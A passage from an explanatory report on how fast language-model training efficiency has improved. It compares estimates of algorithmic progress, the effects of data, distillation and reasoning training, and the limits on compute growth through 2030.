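a year. The range is from 1× to 50×, mostly because k is so uncertain. With only the Llama 2 family the estimate is 4×, and with only Llama 3.1 it is about 20×. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so a given improvement in method is worth more compute. Ho and colleagues suspect that the Llama 3.1 value is misleading but found no good reason to exclude it.

Compute growth of 5× a year would add 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units of capability annually, about as much as the 0.30 from better methods. By this estimate, scale and algorithms contributed roughly equally from 2023 to 2025, whereas in the Shapley analysis of earlier language models, most of the improvement came from scale. The two studies measure performance differently, so the contrast is weak evidence that algorithms have become more important.

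### Prices as a cross-check

The price of using models provides a check on algorithmic progress without estimates of training compute. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition between hosting companies keeps profit margins from distorting the trend, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year.

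The price of a token has fallen much faster, by about 37× a year at the median level in Scher's data. But newer models often generate many more tokens before answering, so the price of a complete answer is the better measure.

The 3× figure matches the estimate from perplexity, but it measures the efficiency of running a model, which can improve without any reduction in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, argues that most of the fall comes from distilling ever better large models into small ones. The agreement between the two figures therefore does not strongly support either.

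The same essay gives an example based on training cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, nearly 600 times less. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about six. The remaining factor of 100 works out to 1.9× a year. It includes better use of the chips, which FLOP counts do not measure. The yearly rate is still below most other estimates, perhaps because GPT-2 is so small. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that efficiency gains are much smaller at low compute.

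### When better methods and more compute go together

Developers improved their methods and increased their compute over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at only about 3× a year when they fit a line to capability against compute for all models, because the slope, k, includes some gains that came from better algorithms. When they add time to the same kind of regression, the estimate is about 20× a year.

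In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) identifies another problem with the 2024 equation, which assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Some developers are ahead of others, and the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much compute and data it chooses to use.

The resulting bias could go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes the whole gain to data, so it overestimates the exponent β and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with better methods may beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of progress is too high.

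Whitfill ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed methods vary between developers.

He also offers a first guess at the bias in the 2024 study. Experiments that trained models with the same methods but different amounts of data gave β ≈ 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found 0.04. Since g_D is 0.036 divided by β, the higher exponent would reduce it from 0.90 to 0.10. The data needed for a given loss would fall by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 2.5. In *Gradient Updates*, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

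However, the factor of nine is probably too high. The experiments that gave 0.37 used an equation with an irreducible loss E, while the 2024 study set E to zero. Subtracting E makes the remaining loss fall faster in proportion, so the exponent is larger even without selection bias. Kaplan and colleagues also ran experiments with fixed methods, but used no E, and found that loss fell with compute to the power of −0.048. This is about twice the exponent of roughly −0.025 that the 2024 study's results imply if a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data. (The paper gives −1/20, which seems to leave out that compute depends on the product of the two.) Ho and colleagues doubt that E explains the difference, because including it hardly changed their exponents. They suggest instead that the cause is the limited range of compute in their data.

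Estimating k within families of models, as in the 2025 paper, avoids this bias in the effect of compute but leaves very few models to work with. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the algorithms or the compute themselves.

### Benchmarks, distillation and post-training

If developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, scores rise faster than real ability, which makes progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

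The effect on the estimated rate could still be noticeable. If the whole 0.12 units were spurious and had built up over two years, b would have risen by 0.237 a year instead of 0.297, and compute would have fallen 4× a year instead of 6×. The test would also fail to detect any tuning that raised scores on both groups equally.

Distilled models look efficient because their training compute excludes the compute used to train the larger model they learned from. For example, Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT and needed only 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, although developers often do not disclose distillation. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5×. Scher included distilled models because he wanted to know how little compute a developer needs to reach an existing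 level of ability, and most developers can learn from existing models.

Post-training makes some estimates of algorithmic progress too low and others too high. The 2024 study measures only how well a model predicts text, so it misses any gain from post-training, such as the roughly tenfold saving in compute that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training. Studies based on benchmark scores capture these gains, but their compute figures usually cover only pre-training, so they overstate the efficiency of models whose scores come partly from reinforcement learning. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, which would make this second error small, but he names Grok 4 as an exception.

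Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about 7.5 months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens. Scher does not consider the higher running cost a major problem, because completing a single task usually costs little, and he thinks it matters more whether a model can do the task at all. Shah objects that running costs also matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

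### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models would improve in a year through better methods if compute stayed the same.

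Catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier because the measurement requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods would have worked with much more compute than anyone used with them. Researchers can train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate, but they seldom have direct evidence at the larger scale.

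Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil the leading model or train on text it has generated. They also know that the goal is achievable, and often know something about how the leader achieved it. Shah adds that it is easier to improve on a model whose developer used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. He suggests separate estimates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

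Algorithmic progress could conceivably be faster at the frontier if extra compute brought diminishing returns there, because matching a better method would then take enormously more compute. Scher thinks it is unclear how quickly returns diminish on practical tasks.

His best guess for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He applied it to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He expected some model to reach 65 within a year with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used. Their forecasts were close, although they disagreed about the method. Checking them requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its benchmarks over time.

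### A best guess of 10× a year

The main estimates, converted to annual rates, are these:

| Source | Models | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
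| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 2023 to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Unlike the earlier studies' estimates, his is meant to cover all of training, including post-training. He stressed that the evidence was poor and that his answer might change from day to day.

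He gave several reasons for expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve at least a few-fold each year. Different methods all produce rates of this size, which he doubts is a coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with about the same training compute, which suggests progress of 2× to 5× a year. His figure also broadly matches a 2025 guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

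None of this evidence is very strong. The methods share much of their data and many weaknesses, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Amodei may be counting some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Treating that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice, because the larger cluster already appears as growth in compute.

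The case for algorithmic progress as fast as 10× a year depends mostly on post-training and on newer studies that use benchmarks. For pre-training alone, about 3× a year is better supported. Ho himself finds the higher rate hard to reconcile with how models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have quite similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would mean a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between them.

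## What experiments show about the sources of algorithmic progress

Experiments suggest that the largest single source of algorithmic progress in language models was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The switch saves more compute in larger training runs. The other design changes that researchers have tested save much less. Better data and reasoning training explain part of the faster progress on benchmarks, but researchers have measured both only roughly.

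### What individual changes save

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own models instead of comparing published ones. They began with ablations, putting one older component into a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The model was a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, and the target loss was 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

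| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm (simpler normalisation) | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
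| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers passed between layers in a steady range. The optimiser sets how far each parameter moves at each step, and position encoding represents each token's place in the text. The activation function applies a nonlinear function to each layer's output so that the network can represent more than straight-line relationships. No single change halved the compute needed.

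The savings also overlap. Without the optimiser, the separate figures multiply to 3.55×, but a transformer with all of the older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts aren't designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

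Three other improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the group took estimates from other studies: about 2× for mixtures of experts, up to 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×. The observational estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000×, nearly 300 times as large.

### Gains that grow with compute

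The missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations. Suppose that error falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is compute in units of the amount at which the two do equally well. An old-method run of 100 units has an error of 100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79, which the new method reaches with 10 units. For an old-method run of 10,000 units, the new method needs 100. In general it needs √C, so the gain is

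C / √C = √C

Now suppose that developers switch to the new method, make no further algorithmic improvements, and increase compute 4× a year. Compared with an old-method run of each year's size, the new method's compute saving doubles annually. An analyst therefore measures progress of 2× a year with the old method as the reference, but no progress with the new method as the reference.

The rate also depends on which method's compute is growing. If the new method uses C units of compute, the old one needs C² units to match it, so the efficiency gain is a factor of C. This gain grows 4× a year because C does.

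Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic version of the example, using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The 2× is constant because the group assumes that mixtures of experts save the same factor of compute at every scale.

### Transformers and LSTMs

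To find out whether real methods behave this way, the group trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

| Model | Exponent on compute | Cut in remaining loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with older components | −0.089 | 19% |
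| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate as compute increases, so the components in the ablations reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale. LSTMs improve more slowly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The benefit of switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between model size and data to the more even Chinchilla split also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute the Chinchilla split needs to match the loss from Kaplan's split. By their formula, the two splits are equally good at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the Chinchilla split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

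These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's split, but at least one important model, GPT-3, was trained differently. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's formula gives a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, Kaplan's split would have required 11 times as much compute as the best split, and OpenAI's choice required about three times as much as the best split.

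Extending all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the group assigns to notable models in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other design changes and mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the total. Spread over the eleven years from 2012, 3,360× is about 2.1× a year.

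The total would have been much lower if compute had stayed small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which estimated a gain of 21,400× by 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments used far less compute than the training runs they are meant to explain. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the scaling runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho criticised an earlier version of the work for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, since the scale dependence could change at larger scales.

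The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. The 352× and 3.7× gains together mean that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. Starting from an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP shortens the extrapolation and gives a much smaller gain. According to the fitted curves, a transformer with the older components would match that LSTM with about 230 times less compute.

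Small errors in the exponents therefore change the estimated total gain a lot. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The confidence intervals for the exponents are much narrower than 25%, but they leave out the effect of imperfect training settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and have published little about scaling LSTMs. With equal effort, LSTMs might have done better, which would shrink the gap.

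The estimated total gain has also changed between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930× for the same period, about twice the latest figure. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so this conclusion is more robust than the total.

The total of 3,360× is probably too low because it assumes that mixtures of experts are only twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports experiments on more than 300 models in which this advantage grew with compute. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters was more than seven times as efficient as its ordinary equivalent. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Assuming 7× instead of 2× would raise the total to about 11,800×,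 although developers learned some of the best ways to scale these models only after 2023.

### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in 2024, shows how fast methods improve when scale and data stay the same. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as they can. In the main track, a model may use about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The organisers log every record with its code and training curve.

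The compute needed at this size fell roughly 30-fold from GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, or about 1.6× a year. The competition measures time, so the FLOP figures are estimates. They suggest that almost all of the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, and that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting code was already highly optimised, so there was little to gain from using the chips better.

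A rate of 1.6× a year compounds to a gain of nearly 7× from 2019 to 2023, while the LSTM and transformer experiments predict less than 3× at this scale. Either the experiments miss some useful innovations or the speedrun overstates progress. Some speedrun records rely on tricks that the competition's founder does not expect to work in larger models, and years of competition over one target encourage entrants to tune for it.

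Small-scale tests can also fail to show an innovation's main benefit. Some changes matter because they keep very large training runs stable or make long texts practical to process. Such changes may make a large model possible even if they save no FLOP in a small one.

### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Loss is hard to compare across datasets because a model is usually best at predicting text that resembles its training data. Two studies that measure performance differently can therefore reach different conclusions about how much the choice of training data matters.

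Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions similar to benchmark tasks. He also points to developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

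Millidge calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3 was also trained on far more data than Llama 2 (36 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion), so data quality cannot explain the whole difference. Millidge proposes a direct test that would train old and new designs on both old and new datasets with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best split between model size and data, then measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

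Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, multiplying the separate compute gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, while changing the recipe and dataset together gave 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. As in the ablations, combining separately measured gains overstates the total.

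The measured gain from better data depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks use ordinary English prose. The datasets could have ranked differently on a programming test.

The gain may also shrink in larger models, which can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Small models have less capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers with large budgets have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that filtering helps at low compute, but not filtering at all is best with enough compute. If so, the 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a poor guide to runs a million times larger. Evidence from somewhat larger runs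 is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but a new dataset from the researchers who ran the comparison was ten times as efficient.

Replications of GPT-2 also suggest a moderate gain from data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained the smallest version on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a modern web dataset (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). OpenAI probably used about 100 billion tokens for the original. Karpathy also matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational text. He therefore used roughly a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI for the small model and a quarter to a third as many for the large one.

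Better text is only part of the reason. The original dataset had roughly 9 billion tokens, so OpenAI must have gone over it about ten times to train on 100 billion. By the formula for repeated data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ten passes are worth about 70 billion fresh tokens, so repetition wasted less than a third of the training. Another reason is that 100 billion tokens is about 800 per parameter for the smallest model, far more than it could use efficiently. The large model, with about 65 per parameter, is a fairer comparison. OpenAI has not published how many tokens it used, so all of these factors could be off several-fold.

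Karpathy's later nanochat achieved a hundredfold saving over GPT-2 that cheaper hardware does not explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this saving might break down into 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering that makes better use of the chips, and 8× from better data. The essay offers these factors as a plausibility check, not a measurement. The 5× factor is about 1.26× a year over seven years, close to the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han measured for training recipes.

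Distillation can save more compute, but the amount depends on whether the original model's training is counted. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If BERT's own training is included, the total is 103%, so nothing is saved. If BERT's training is split between two distilled models, each accounts for 53% of BERT's compute. Epoch AI's Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find fast progress, so distillation and synthetic data cannot fully explain it.

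### Reasoning training

The experiments above also leave out post-training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much the first reasoning models gained from post-training. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. They used the curve to estimate the pre-training compute a conventional model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's probable base model.

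On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much pre-training compute. The equivalent increase in compute for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Part of this gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still showed about half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which would make each half a gain of roughly 3×. But even then, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The comparison also assumes that the newer model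 is simply the older one with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Like the regressions on published models, the fitted curve attributes some of the gains from better pre-training methods to compute, so it may underestimate the gain from reasoning.

The gain also varies between tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, including tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics, where a program can check the answers, improved most. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures that emphasise programming and mathematics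 but not in WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML V2 series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show an acceleration that did occur.

Researchers do not know whether the gain from reasoning training depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models seem to reach a lower ceiling. Nobody has published a curve relating that gain to pre-training compute.

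### Which observed gains the experiments explain

The experiments come closest to explaining the perplexity-based estimate of a 22,000× gain from 2012 to 2023. The reconstructed total of 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller, a gap of about 1.2× a year, and better data and tokenization could account for most of it. However, the extrapolation is so uncertain that it is consistent with totals from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and 22,000× may itself be too high, given Whitfill's criticism. The agreement shows that a few scale-dependent changes could produce a gain of this size, but it does not confirm the estimate.

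Scale dependence cannot explain why the compute needed to reach a fixed score keeps falling. If every developer used the same transformer design, data and training, that compute would stay the same no matter how large other runs became. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed falls by 16× to 60× a year. This fall must therefore come from new methods, better data, distillation, reasoning training or errors in the estimates.

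For 2023 to 2025, the measured gains add up to a substantial part of the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. At Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57× a year, better data and recipes would reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 2.5 over two years. A tenfold gain from reasoning training would raise the reduction to a factor of 25, or 5× a year, close to the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks. But this calculation applies results from small models to large ones, counts the benefit of longer answers as training efficiency, and assumes that the gains multiply, although they did not in the experiments.

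Algorithmic progress at rates of 16× a year or more remains mostly unexplained, though undisclosed distillation is a plausible cause. No public experiment has measured how much data quality, distillation and post-training each contribute at the scale of frontier models.

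## How long compute growth can continue

The largest training runs can probably keep growing about 5× a year until around 2028 if developers devote a larger share of their chips to single runs. After that, runs can grow only as fast as developers' supply of chips, probably 2.5× to 3× a year unless spending accelerates. A run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, still looks feasible by the end of 2030.

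### The record of earlier projections

The trend that OpenAI published in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, ended with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Grok 4 came out almost 93 months later, which is time for 27.3 doublings. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have used

1.4 × 10²³ × 2^27.3 ≈ 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 46,000 times less.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Epoch AI's newer, much lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero implies growth of 4.2× a year, which would give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, 12 times too low. That estimate probably leaves out the simulated games, which, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, took roughly 100 times as much compute as training the network itself.

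Some early readers doubted that the 2018 trend could last. The forum essay *On AI and Compute* describes responses by two of them, Carey and Ben Garfinkel, who both thought the pace unsustainable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out when it would become unaffordable. Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they priced the trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then calculated when a single training run would cost as much as some famous projects:

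| Comparison | Cost | Date on the 2018 trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (fusion research) | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's US economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | the whole economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would hardly have helped. When the compute used in training doubles every 3.4 months, halving its price delays each date by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser found that even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost of training would still pass US GDP in May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar limit, because by December 2025 one model would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had underestimated the number of chips tenfold, that date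 would have been only one year later.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. They were right, as the largest run in Epoch AI's table at the end of 2021 had used about 40 times less compute than the trend implied. They also expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger runs, but the compute used in the largest run grew 250-fold between the end of 2021 and mid-2025. They had doubted that developers could coordinate enough chips to train models much beyond a trillion parameters, because communication between the chips would become congested. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted slower growth in the early 2020s and apparently weakening demand for the largest models.

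Extrapolations at 4× to 5× a year have done much better. In 2024 Epoch AI started from GPT-3's compute and calculated what each rate would have given for two later models:

| Model | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI chose the rates after seeing both models, so this isn't a true forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3's release, growth was 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the estimate, but its top is almost nine times its bottom.

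Grok 4 is a fairer test because Epoch AI recommended 4× to 5× per year as a baseline for future growth more than a year before the model's release. Extending those rates from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to July 2025 gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is within that range, but it is uncertain and covers only one model.

The successful projections used hundreds of models spanning more than a decade and extended only a few years ahead. The 2018 trend was based on 15 systems from a period when developers were moving from a couple of chips to large clusters, a one-time change. Its cost also gave reason to doubt that it would last. If a dollar buys about 1.4× as much computing each year, compute growth of 11.5× a year requires spending to grow 8× a year. Compute growth of 4× to 5× a year requires spending to grow only about 3×, which a fast-growing industry can sustain for longer.

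### Limits on a training run in 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
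| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and roughly what 4× annual growth from 2024 would produce.

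**Power.** Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's.

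It would be hard to supply that much power at a single site. Northern Virginia, the largest data centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres with a combined peak capacity of 5 GW, and Epoch AI expected about 10 GW there by 2030. A training run spread over several regions could use more power. Epoch AI projected 90 GW of data centre capacity across the country by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses. If the company with the most capacity had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have about 8 GW.

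New power stations would add to the power supply at an affordable price. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. The United States has built many power stations before, adding a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Connecting the power is harder, because transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and new generators had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

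Training across distant sites is technically plausible. Each site can process part of a batch (a group of training examples) and exchange results with the others only when the batch ends. This exchange takes at least 110 milliseconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links also need enough bandwidth to carry the updates, but Epoch AI considered extra fibre cheap compared with the chips.

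**Chips.** Epoch AI considered the main bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than the factories that make processors. It expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

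**Data.** The range for data is wide because, under the Chinchilla law, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold uncertainty in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty in compute. The upper end includes images and video as well as text. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which it thought might remove this limit while roughly doubling the compute for a run.

**Latency.** However many chips a developer has, each batch must pass through the network's layers in order, and the next batch must wait for the update. The shortest possible run lasts

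time = (D / B) × L × t

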